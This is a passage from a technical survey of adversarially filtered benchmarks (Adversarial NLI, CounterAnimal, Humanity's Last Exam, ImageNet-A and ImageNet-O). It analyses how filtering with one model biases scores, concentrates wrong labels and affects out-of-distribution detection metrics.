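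Phang and colleagues also examined the labels that five people had given each test example in MNLI and SNLI. The stronger the filter model, the more often those people had disagreed about the examples that survived. The labellers had agreed about nearly all the examples that the filter discarded in its first round. The surviving examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a single official answer does not distinguish between these possibilities.

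### Test questions written to fool a model

In a related method, people write new examples for a model to answer and keep the ones it gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method to collect sentence pairs in three rounds, and other people checked that the intended answers were right. The dataset was meant to remain a challenge "even for as yet undiscovered models and architectures".

Phang and colleagues found that most models scored about as well as random guessing on the second and third rounds. The largest DeBERTa models were the main exceptions. RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had been trying to fool in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. A model that lacked the necessary skill would guess and get about a third right. A score well below a third is a sign that someone chose the questions because this model favored wrong answers to them.

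Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue against building benchmarks by either filtering or this kind of writing. (Bowman also worked on the study by Phang and colleagues.) A new model can score well on a filtered set by making fewer errors than the filter model or merely by making different ones, because filtering has removed the examples that would reveal them. Researchers could exploit this, for instance by avoiding the text on which the filter model was pretrained, and might then produce models that are "different without being better".

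They also object that a filter can remove every test of a skill that the filter model has mastered. If a ResNet-50 always recognises a dragonfly in close-up, ImageNet-A will contain no such pictures, and a later model that fails on them will not score any lower.

Bowman and Dahl would prefer to keep ordinary test sets and make them broader, larger and better labelled. By their figures, a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes roughly a hundred times as many. Filtering is tempting because it avoids the need for so many examples by concentrating on those that models still get wrong. Bowman and Dahl do see a use for occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool. Such contests treat the systems alike, unlike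 a fixed set built against one of them.

### CounterAnimal, with CLIP in place of ResNet-50

CounterAnimal comes closest to an ImageNet-A built around a different kind of image model, CLIP. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that most robustness tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and so may make CLIP look more robust than it is. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions from the web, and they classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo".

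The team downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, one of the sources of ImageNet-A. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the background in the rest. Then they ran a reference model on the photographs, a CLIP model with the ViT-B/32 architecture, trained on the LAION-400M collection of captioned images. They kept an animal if its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

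This filter is less strict than ImageNet-A's because it selects whole groups of photographs, so a polar bear on grass stays in the hard group even if the reference model classified it correctly. The easy group also provides a built-in comparison, which ImageNet-A lacks.

Wang, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped less between the groups for most ImageNet-trained networks than for most CLIP models. The drop was 30.2 points for the reference model and 15.4 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious cues in this dataset, whereas test sets built around ImageNet models usually show the opposite.

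However, the ResNet-50 also did much better on the easy photographs. The last column of the next table therefore compares each CLIP model with a hypothetical ImageNet-trained network that has the same accuracy on the easy photographs. We estimated that network's accuracy on the hard photographs by interpolating linearly between the two ImageNet-trained networks with the nearest accuracies on the easy photographs, one higher and one lower.

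| CLIP model and training data | Shared with the reference model | Easy group | Hard group | Difference from ImageNet-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | Everything | 67.1% | 37.0% | −11.5 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | Architecture | 72.9% | 48.7% | −6.9 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | Architecture | 69.1% | 45.6% | −5.3 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | Training data | 73.1% | 52.2% | −3.6 |
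| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | Training data | 80.9% | 63.3% | −3.5 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | Neither | 85.4% | 70.3% | −5.3 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | Neither | 73.1% | 56.6% | +0.8 |

The reference model has by far the largest deficit, so part of the 30-point fall comes from using that model to choose the photographs. Other CLIP models that share neither its architecture nor its training data score from about five points below comparable ImageNet networks to nearly two above, and most score below. CLIP models thus appear to be modestly weaker on these photographs, and the selection exaggerates this weakness for the reference model. These estimates are rough, particularly for the models near 70% on the easy group, because the only ImageNet networks to compare them with are AlexNet and an old VGG.

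Wang, Lin and colleagues partly allowed for the problem by leaving out every CLIP model with the ViT-B/32 architecture or LAION-400M training data when they studied the effects of model size and amount of training data. They also report that for two of the 45 animals, some other CLIP models did better on the hard group than on the easy one, which suggests that the chosen backgrounds were too specific to the reference model.

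Later work questions whether backgrounds explain the drops in accuracy at all. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), two large CLIP models lost about 10 and 6 points between the groups, and masking out the background hardly changed these losses. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the difficulty to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. Selecting groups by a model's accuracy finds ones that are hard for that model, but the builders' theory about why they are hard has to be tested separately.

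### Humanity's Last Exam

Screening questions against models is still common for tests of large language models. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions and tried them on several leading models before submitting them. The public set has 2,500 questions, many at graduate level or beyond, in over a hundred subjects. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ImageNet-A, is one of the paper's senior authors.

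The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, along with o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A short-answer question could advance only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance if at most one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. They could also revise a question that a model had answered correctly through faulty reasoning, for example by adding answer choices, so the process combined filtering with writing questions that models would get wrong.

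At launch, the scores on the questions without images were:

| Model | Used for screening | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The screening models score above zero because their answers vary between attempts, and the team chose to keep questions these models sometimes got right. ImageNet-A's twenty answers would have eliminated many of them. Keeping them may also explain why the screening models' scores overlap with those of other models. Grok 2 took no part in the screening but scored lower than three of the models that did.

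The screening did affect the lowest scores. About 24% of the full set is multiple-choice, with at least five options per question, so guessing on those and leaving the rest blank could score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored lower on the full set. The screening seems to have favoured questions with attractive wrong answers, which also misled a model that the contributors had not used.

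In February 2026, *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported that the top score on the public leaderboard had risen to about 38%. Newer models have probably raised it further. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Also in February 2026, Texas A&M University (2026) still described the test as one that current AI systems "consistently fail", and its summary did not mention that contributors had discarded the questions those systems could answer.

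As with SWAG, the rise has two possible sources. Newer models know more and reason better, and they also differ from the 2024 models that screened the questions. A random sample of questions from before the screening would help separate these effects, because a model that was different but no better would score higher than the 2024 models on the screened questions but not on the sample.

The labels raise the same problem as in the study by Phang and colleagues. In an audit of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers, even after the question writers had a chance to respond. If all of those answers were wrong, a perfect expert would score only about 85%.

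### Ways to reduce dependence on one filter model

The most obvious remedy is to filter with several dissimilar models. For ImageNet-A, these could have been a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a CLIP-style model, had the last two existed in 2019. Keeping only the photographs that all of them misclassify spreads the penalty across architectures, and those photographs are better evidence of a shared weakness. Models unlike any of the filters still have an advantage.

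Adding a second filter model also raises the share of bad labels. Suppose a pool of 10,000 photographs includes 100 with wrong labels. Good models will nearly always be marked wrong on these, so the first filter might leave 1,000 photographs, 10% of them mislabelled. If a second, dissimilar model correctly classifies 400 of the 900 correctly labelled photographs, removing those leaves 600, of which 17% are mislabelled. Phang and colleagues likewise expect that combining filter models would reduce the unfairness but not the concentration of disputed labels.

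A better use of several filters might be to build a separate test set with each one and average a model's scores over the sets filtered by unrelated models. AdversarialQA, a reading test, already has separate questions collected against three different models. This takes more work, but it shows directly how much a ranking depends on the filter.

Leaving models related to the filter model out of the ranking takes no extra work, and Phang and colleagues recommend at least not using the filter model itself to measure how hard a set is. For ImageNet-A, this clearly rules out the published ResNet-50, but any boundary beyond that is arbitrary. DenseNet-121 is not a ResNet, but its errors on ordinary photographs overlap with a ResNet-50's almost as much as a second ResNet-50's do. Excluding related models also leaves no results for people who use ResNets, who most need to know how well those models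 work.

Sampling the unfiltered pool, as suggested earlier for the dragonfly photographs, avoids both problems because nobody has to decide which models are related. The sample can be small. For a model that gets 90% right, 1,000 randomly chosen photographs are enough to estimate accuracy with a margin of error of about two points. The filtered set is still needed to rank the best classifiers, but this estimate is precise enough to show whether a model that gains twenty points on the filtered photographs has become better at recognising objects or mainly makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50.

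## What the remaining photographs show: small objects, busy backgrounds and wrong labels

A photograph labeled "dragonfly" can survive the ImageNet-A filter because the insect is tiny, another object dominates the picture, or the pose is rare in ImageNet. The photograph may also contain no dragonfly, in which case the error is in the label. Researchers need to know how common each case is to interpret a low score.

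### What the builders noticed

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of photographs that the filter models had misclassified, and they describe several kinds of failure. Networks seem to apply some classes too broadly. A network may give the label "tricycle" to bicycles and circular shapes, "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators, or "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of the spider) to any pattern of thin radiating lines. Networks also seem to rely too heavily on colour and texture.

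Other errors seem to come from spurious cues in the background, such as snow for shovels, wood for nails, and leafy branches for capuchin monkeys. Predictions can also change erratically with the framing. In different pictures of a swimming alligator, classifiers predicted a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

These descriptions are plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test them. They looked only at failures, and a background common in the whole pool will appear in many misclassified photographs even if it did not cause the errors. To show that snow caused the network to predict "shovel", they would have had to remove the snow and run the network again, or compare how often it predicts "shovel" for photographs of the same object with and without snow.

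### Heat maps of the background

Li and colleagues suggested a more specific explanation, that ImageNet-A photographs have larger, more cluttered and more unusual backgrounds. They had compared ImageNet and ImageNet-A photographs of stingrays and red foxes, and then of other classes. Most of ImageNet's stingrays, for example, are in water, while some of ImageNet-A's lie on the shore.

They then ran ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. It got six right. For each error they used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a chosen class. In about 70% of the errors, the regions behind the wrong answer did not overlap the object. In one case, the model labeled a stingray a "volcano" with 88% confidence because of the ground around it.

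When Li and colleagues made heat maps for the correct class instead, the maps often marked the object. The network had apparently detected some evidence of the stingray, but too little to outweigh the surroundings. This is only suggestive, because they judged the overlap by eye and did not make the same maps for ordinary ImageNet photographs. A heat map for "volcano" will also tend to mark whatever looks most like a volcano, whether or not the background caused the error.

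### Cropping the photographs by hand

A more direct test is to remove the background. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each ImageNet-A photograph, and Li and colleagues ran the same networks, without further training, on the contents of the boxes.

| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, published weights | 0.00% | 25.17% | 25.2 |
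| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% | 24.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 29.0 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 38.03% | 23.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 11.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% | 14.9 |

(SE blocks are a simple form of attention, and AdvProp is a training method that uses pixel-level attacks as additional training images.)

Every network improved a great deal, but cropping removes the surroundings and also enlarges the object, because the program stretches the crop to the network's usual input size. Li and colleagues reduced the input size after cropping only for EfficientNet-B7, from 600 to 400 pixels, which may partly explain its smaller gains.

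To separate the two effects, they sorted the crops by the size the object would have in a 224-pixel version of the whole photograph. They gave each group to the published ResNet-50 at roughly that size. For example, they input a 107 by 73 pixel object at 112 by 112 pixels. They also repeated the test with the width and height of every input doubled.

| Longer side of the object | Photographs | Accuracy near original size | Accuracy at double size |
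|---|---|---|---|
| 113 to 224 pixels | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 57 to 112 pixels | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 29 to 56 pixels | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 15 to 28 pixels | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 14 pixels or fewer | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise from 0% to 16.94% mainly to removing the background and the further rise to 25.17% mainly to enlarging the object. If they are right, removing the background accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

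That split is doubtful, partly because the published ResNet-50 starts at exactly 0% because of how the images were selected. Any change to the input will change some of the network's answers, and a few of the new ones will be correct even if the change doesn't make the object clearer.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report results in *ImageNet-Hard* that help estimate this effect. They tested the same network on many differently framed versions of each photograph and took its most confident answer. Accuracy was 3.0% with nine crops at about the ordinary scale and 2.8% with a set of zoomed-out versions. A standard ten-crop test gave 2.4%, although the ImageNet-A filter was supposed to have removed any photograph with a correct crop, presumably because the test's crops differed slightly from the filter's. Reframing that doesn't isolate or enlarge the object therefore seems to add two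 or three points, which leaves about 14 of the 17.

The object sizes were not quite constant either. Li and colleagues rounded each object up to the next available input size, so an object 60 pixels long grew to 112. If sizes were spread evenly within each group, the average enlargement was about 40%. Doubling the input size added ten points overall, so a 40% enlargement might account for around five of the remaining 14. But ResNet-50 was trained on 224-pixel images and probably does worse on very small inputs, which would hide part of the benefit of removing the background. The experiment supports the conclusion that background and size both have substantial effects, but it does not support a two-to-one ratio between them.

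The row for the largest objects covers 2,140 photographs, or 29% of the total, in which the object spans more than half of the picture in at least one direction. These photographs have relatively little background to remove, and ResNet-50 still gets 88% of them wrong after cropping. Doubling the input size hardly helps. For most of them, the difficulty probably lies in the label or in the object, which may be partly hidden, badly lit or in an odd pose.

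Cropping also helps on photographs that were chosen without regard to model errors. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports an increase of around 20% to 30% when networks classify isolated objects in ObjectNet, a test set of household objects. Clutter is therefore a common problem for networks trained on ImageNet. To find out whether adversarial filtering selected for cluttered photographs, researchers would have to crop a random sample of the candidate pool and compare the gain with that on the filtered photographs.

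### Letting a detector find the object

Hand-drawn boxes supply the object's location, which would not be available in practice. Li and colleagues therefore also tested Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. They trained it on ImageNet photographs that had boxes for the 200 ImageNet-A classes. For each test photograph, they took the class of the box with the highest confidence score as the detector's answer.

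With a ResNet-50 inside the detector, accuracy was 10.23%, compared with 3.91% for the ResNet-50 classifier trained on images of the same size. With a ResNeXt-101, the detector reached 22.31% and the classifier 7.43%. Better localisation could explain these gains, but the detectors also had extra training on exactly the classes in the test.

The EfficientNet-B7 experiment avoids most of this problem. Li and colleagues did not have the resources to train a detector around such a large network, so they took the 20 most promising regions from the ResNeXt-101 detector and ran the unchanged EfficientNet-B7 on each. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, about two-thirds of the gain from cropping by hand, without anyone marking where the object was.

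Results with SE blocks also hint that background matters. Adding them raised the ResNeXt-101 classifier's score from 7.43% to 15.32% but made almost no difference inside the detector, which scored 22.17% with them and 22.31% without. Li and colleagues suggest that SE blocks and detection both reduce the influence of the background, so a network that has one gains little from the other.

### Zooming in on the photographs

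Taesiri and colleagues used a cruder method that needs neither boxes nor a detector. Simply enlarging every ImageNet-A photograph and keeping the centre raised the published ResNet-50 from 0.09% to 14.58%. In another test, they ran networks on many enlarged crops of each photograph and took the most confident answer. They tried this on four ResNet-50s that differ only in training:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Usual single crop | Most confident of many enlarged crops | Gain in points |
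|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, published weights | 0.21% | 16.11% | 15.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.94% | 27.93% | 24.0 |
| MoEx and CutMix | 8.60% | 24.72% | 16.1 |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 16.62% | 29.65% | 13.0 |

The last three networks did not start at zero accuracy, and two of them gained at least as much from zooming as the published one, so escaping the filter's selection cannot explain most of the improvement. ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on ImageNet, also gained 15 points, so the benefit is not limited to ResNets.

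Taesiri and colleagues ran the same procedure on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it lowered the published ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points. This is good evidence that objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small for the way pictures are normally framed for classifiers. Li and colleagues could not show this with cropping because they did not crop ordinary photographs for comparison.

The objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture. Taesiri and colleagues divided each picture into a three-by-three grid and checked whether ResNet-50 could classify it correctly at any of several scales around each grid point. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst outer position, compared with a gap of one to five points on ImageNet and two sets of drawings and other renditions. They worry that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on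 the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. Photographers who point the camera at an animal but can't get close to it could produce this bias.

By contrast, the largest version of CLIP that Taesiri and colleagues tested in this experiment scored 71.28% with the usual crop, and its accuracy fell when they zoomed in or out on the centre. They leave the reason open. CLIP may cope better with small objects, or it may need the surroundings, since earlier research found that it struggles with tightly cropped objects.

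They also made 324 versions of each photograph, using 36 scales and nine positions, and counted a photograph as solved if the network got any version right. ResNet-50 solved 66.68% of ImageNet-A this way, but by their own calculation, guessing could solve every photograph in 324 attempts, because there are only 200 classes. With the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 solved 55.68%, compared with 18% for guessing. This comparison is more informative, but it still overstates what zooming can achieve in practice, because a deployed system has no label to show which of its 36 answers is correct.

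To measure clutter, Taesiri and colleagues ran another detector that can recognise 1,203 kinds of object. It found more objects in ImageNet-A photographs than in ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The p-value is tiny, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. But with thousands of photographs, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value, so the result does not establish that the difference is large enough to explain the errors.

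### ImageNet-A-Plus

Li and colleagues used their boxes to build a revised dataset, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which neither background nor object size should be the main obstacle. They discarded photographs in which the object filled less than an eighth of the share of the picture that is usual for its class. They then ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining crops and discarded those it classified correctly. Finally, they restored some of the surroundings so that each object filled about as much of the picture as is usual for its class in ImageNet, which is 68% for a red fox and 12% for a volleyball.

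This left 3,286 photographs. ResNet-50 recognised 25.17% of the 7,373 crops in the earlier test, or about 1,856. If it recognised the same ones here, the size rule alone removed another 2,231 photographs. That would mean that in about 30% of the cropped photographs, the object was less than an eighth of its usual size and ResNet-50 did not recognise it even after cropping.

| Network | The same 3,286 photographs in ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A-Plus |
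|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.23% | 13.39% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 9.59% | 19.72% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 28.61% | 36.33% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 35.48% | 49.57% |

The best network still fails on half of the photographs, each of which shows a single prominent object. Some of the errors resemble those Hendrycks and colleagues described. ResNet-50 labelled a red fox "flamingo", perhaps because of the fox's unusual shape, and labelled a monarch butterfly behind gauze "apron".

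However, the second filter kept ImageNet-A's bias against ResNet-50 and its relatives. EfficientNet-B7 scores 38.09% on all of ImageNet-A but 28.61% on the original versions of these 3,286 photographs, so the second round selected photographs harder for other networks too. If any wrong labels remained, it will also have made them a larger share of the set.

### Why filtering collects wrong labels

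Suppose a share $e$ of the candidate pool has the wrong label, and the filter model misclassifies a share $r$ of the correctly labelled photographs. As in the earlier dragonfly example, nearly all mislabelled photographs pass the filter, so assume that every one does. The share of the kept photographs with wrong labels is then

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,r}$$

If 5% of the pool is mislabelled and the model errs on 10% of the rest, a pool of 1,000 photographs yields 50 mislabelled ones and 95 real errors, so about 34% of the apparent failures are mislabelled. A more accurate filter model would raise that share to more than half if its error rate were 5%.

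The quality of the finished dataset therefore depends on how well reviewers catch bad labels. If they catch 80% of the 50 bad labels and reject no correctly labelled photographs, about 10% of the remaining photographs are still mislabelled. If they catch 95%, the share falls to about 3%.

For ImageNet-A, graduate students did this work, and the volunteers who drew the boxes provided the best check on it. The volunteers dropped 127 of the 7,500 photographs, or 1.7%. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and one labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades but no cucumber slices. Others showed objects from two classes, such as a pug with a basketball, or objects the volunteers could not make out even when they knew the label.

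The true rate of wrong labels could be higher, because it's easy to accept a label that someone has already supplied. A volunteer asked to draw a box around the agama may not notice that the lizard is an iguana. The rate could also be lower, since a photograph that a volunteer cannot recognise may still have the right label. If the rate is near 1.7%, wrong labels would barely affect the difference between scores of 2% and 28%, but they would account for about a third of the errors of a classifier that scores 95%.

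### ImageNet-Hard and the cost of a stronger filter

ImageNet-Hard shows how large the labelling problem can become when a strong model is used with a strict filter. Taesiri and colleagues gathered photographs and drawings from six existing ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-A, along with artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. They kept an image only if a large CLIP model misclassified all 324 zoomed versions of it, which left 13,925 images.

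They then checked the labels in several stages:

| Stage | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP filter | – | 13,925 |
| Obviously unusable images, such as a black square labelled "great white shark" | 295 | 13,630 |
| Images that student reviewers did not accept | 2,280 | 11,350 |
| Classes that overlap, such as "bathtub" and "tub" | 370 | 10,980 |

The students examined 3,133 images that the first author had flagged as ambiguous and rejected nearly three-quarters of them. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining images, about 1,600, still have labelling problems. Including the images already removed, roughly a third of those that fooled CLIP had doubtful labels or were otherwise unsuitable, which is close to the 34% in the example above.

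ImageNet-A contributed very few photographs to this set. CLIP correctly classified at least one of the 324 versions of 98.45% of ImageNet-A's photographs, so only about 116 could enter ImageNet-Hard. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, given so many attempts. Still, a set of photographs that is nearly impossible for one network can contain few that a model trained on different data fails on.

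ImageNet-Hard also puts the filter model at a disadvantage, as is usual with adversarial filtering. The CLIP model used for filtering scores 1.86%, while AlexNet, a much weaker network, scores 7.34%. ResNet-50 scores 14.74%, and the best result, 39.00%, is from an EfficientNet with 800-by-800-pixel input. With 14.7% label noise, a perfect classifier might score only about 85%.

### How well people recognise the photographs

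The models' failures on ImageNet-A would be less interesting if people could not recognise the objects. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, but do not report how many photographs or people the estimate is based on. The estimate is for the graduate students who chose the photographs, so a newcomer would probably do worse.

Li and colleagues tested people on ImageNet-A-Plus. They recruited four adults who had never seen either dataset, trained them on three ImageNet photographs per class, and required them to get at least 90% right on 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two who passed then classified 600 random photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus and scored 79.5% and 76.7%.

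These scores are far above the best network's 49.57%, but they come from two young adults who had already shown that they were good at the task. Both scored lower on these photographs than on ordinary ones, so some of what makes the photographs hard for networks also makes them hard for people. The networks also did better on photographs that both people recognised than on those that one or both missed.

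The overlap between the two people's errors gives another estimate of how many photographs are impossible or mislabelled:

| | Second person right | Second person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person right | 384 | 93 |
| First person wrong | 76 | 47 |

At least one of the two people was right on 553 photographs, or 92%. A wrong label would normally make both of them wrong, so mislabelled and unrecognisable photographs should be among the 47 that both missed. If their errors had been unrelated, they would both have missed about 29 by chance. The excess can be explained if about 5% of the photographs were impossible to get right and the other errors were independent. The real share may be smaller, because some photographs are merely hard for everyone. The correlation between the two people's errors is only 0.18, compared with 0.77 for two ResNet-50s on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most of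 the people's errors were therefore individual slips, perhaps from forgetting one of the 200 classes.

People also need time to recognise some objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used rotated objects, including some that an EfficientNet had misclassified. With no time limit, people took two seconds on average and found the task very easy. Object size also affects people's accuracy when the picture appears only briefly. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (2016), people were about 10 points more accurate when object size stayed fixed than when rotation within the picture stayed fixed.

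Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, used viewing time to measure image difficulty without relying on a model. They showed people 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, each for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts further visual processing. People then chose one of 50 classes. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half the viewers recognised the object.

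ImageNet and ObjectNet had very similar distributions of difficulty by this measure, and both consisted mostly of easy images. Yet ObjectNet is much harder for models than ImageNet, so a test set can be difficult for networks without being especially difficult for people, as ImageNet-A was meant to be. Within each set, though, images that people needed to view for longer were also harder for most models.

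It is still unclear why some images take longer to recognise than others. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing time and the *ImageNet-X* annotations of pose, background and other factors. They observed only that easy images look typical of their class and that hard ones are atypical in many different ways. Any short list of reasons for failure on ImageNet-A, such as small objects and busy backgrounds, may also leave out much of what makes particular photographs hard.

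Mayo and colleagues did not test ImageNet-A, but they estimate that measuring a dataset their way costs only hundreds of dollars. For ImageNet-A, the procedure would need to include whole photographs, because they cropped every image to the object, which removes the clutter that seems to cause many of the errors. An older study, *How hard can it be?* (2017), used uncropped photographs and timed how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 images. Timing people on both whole and cropped ImageNet-A photographs would show whether the surroundings also slow people down or mislead only the networks.

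## ImageNet-O: keeping the unfamiliar objects that a ResNet-50 was sure about

ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier gives low-confidence predictions for objects outside its classes, so that a person or another program can take over. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

### Low confidence as a warning

An OOD detector gives each image an anomaly score and flags the image as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. The usual baseline is the negative of the classifier's highest confidence:

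$$A(x) = -\max_k\, p_k(x)$$

The anomaly score is the negative of the classifier's confidence in its answer, so 98% confidence gives −0.98 and 30% confidence gives −0.30. A higher score marks an image as more anomalous. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that this score separates familiar from unfamiliar images well. Later papers call it MSP, for maximum softmax probability.

Earlier tests of such detectors took their unfamiliar images from unrelated datasets, such as textures, scenes or computer-generated blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that detectors can spot some of these from local pixel patterns alone. They wanted photographs that look like ImageNet-1K's but show objects outside its classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the triceratops in ImageNet-1K. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for these detectors, calls a set like this near-OOD, and calls a set that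 also differs obviously in appearance far-OOD.

### From ImageNet-22K to 2,000 images

The team deleted the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K and kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. Graduate students then picked 2,000 clear images by hand.

ImageNet's organisers collected all of ImageNet-22K in the same way, so the unfamiliar photographs should differ from the familiar ones in subject but not in style. ImageNet-A lacks this advantage because its photographs came from other websites.

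Hendrycks and colleagues describe this filter in less detail than the one for ImageNet-A. They do not report what level of confidence counted as high or how many images passed, and they do not mention a second network or multiple crops. We therefore can't calculate how strict the filter was.

For the familiar images, the team used the 10,000 validation images from 200 ImageNet-1K classes, a different set from ImageNet-A's. Only 16 of the classes are animals, none of them dogs, and most of the rest are household objects, tools and food. They also include honeycomb, medicine chest, pill bottle, Band-Aid, pencil sharpener and eraser, all from groups of overlapping classes that the team had tried to keep out of ImageNet-A. Overlap matters less here because a detector is not scored on naming the class. It could still lower the score a little, since a classifier may split its confidence between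 "medicine chest" and "pill bottle" when a photograph shows both, making a familiar image look anomalous.

### AUPR and its chance level

Researchers score detectors on ImageNet-O by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). They sort all 12,000 images from highest anomaly score to lowest and flag them in that order. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of the 2,000 unfamiliar images flagged so far. If the first 1,000 flagged images include 300 unfamiliar ones, precision is 30% and recall is 15%.

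AUPR is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%. If $f_i$ familiar images come before the $i$-th unfamiliar one in the sorted list, then

$$\text{AUPR} \approx \frac{1}{2000}\sum_{i=1}^{2000}\frac{i}{i+f_i}$$

A perfect detector puts no familiar image ahead of an unfamiliar one, so every $f_i$ is 0 and the AUPR is 100%. In a random order, about five familiar images accompany each unfamiliar one, so $f_i \approx 5i$ and every term is about one-sixth. This gives the chance level:

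$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000+10{,}000} = 16.67\%$$

The worst possible detector would flag all 10,000 familiar images first and score about 8.8%.

The chance level depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. It would fall to 3.8% if the familiar images were all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set, so AUPRs from test sets with different mixes are not comparable.

### Scores at and below chance

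Hendrycks and colleagues report these results with the baseline anomaly score:

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.23% |
| AlexNet | 15.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 16.20% |
| *Chance* | *16.67%* |
| VGG-19 | 16.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 17.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.00% |
| Res2Net-50 v1b | 19.50% |
| DeiT-small | 20.9% |
| Res2Net-152 v1b | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

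A score below chance means that the images a network is least sure about generally include fewer unfamiliar ones than a random sample would. The retrained ResNet-50 scores only half a point below chance, so its confidence is nearly useless for this task but not seriously misleading. Even DeiT-base is not much help, because three out of four images it flags, averaged over all levels of recall, show familiar objects.

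A classifier can score low because it assigns too much confidence to unfamiliar objects or too little to familiar ones. The second problem probably explains part of the result for AlexNet, the weakest of these networks on ordinary photographs.

The exact network that did the filtering should score well below chance. Suppose the filter required 90% confidence and the network is less confident than that on 3,000 of the 10,000 familiar photographs. Those 3,000 would come before every ImageNet-O image in the sorted list. If the remaining images were in random order, the AUPR would be about 12%. The retrained ResNet-50 scored four points higher, although the comparison is rough because the filter's actual confidence threshold is unknown.

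Hendrycks and colleagues do not report scores on a random sample of the ImageNet-22K images they selected from, so the filter's effect is as hard to isolate as it is for ImageNet-A.

### Other detectors and the problem with ImageNet-21K

The team also tried three alternatives to the baseline score, none of which helped much:

- A ResNet with an extra branch that learns to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3%, about two points less than the baseline.
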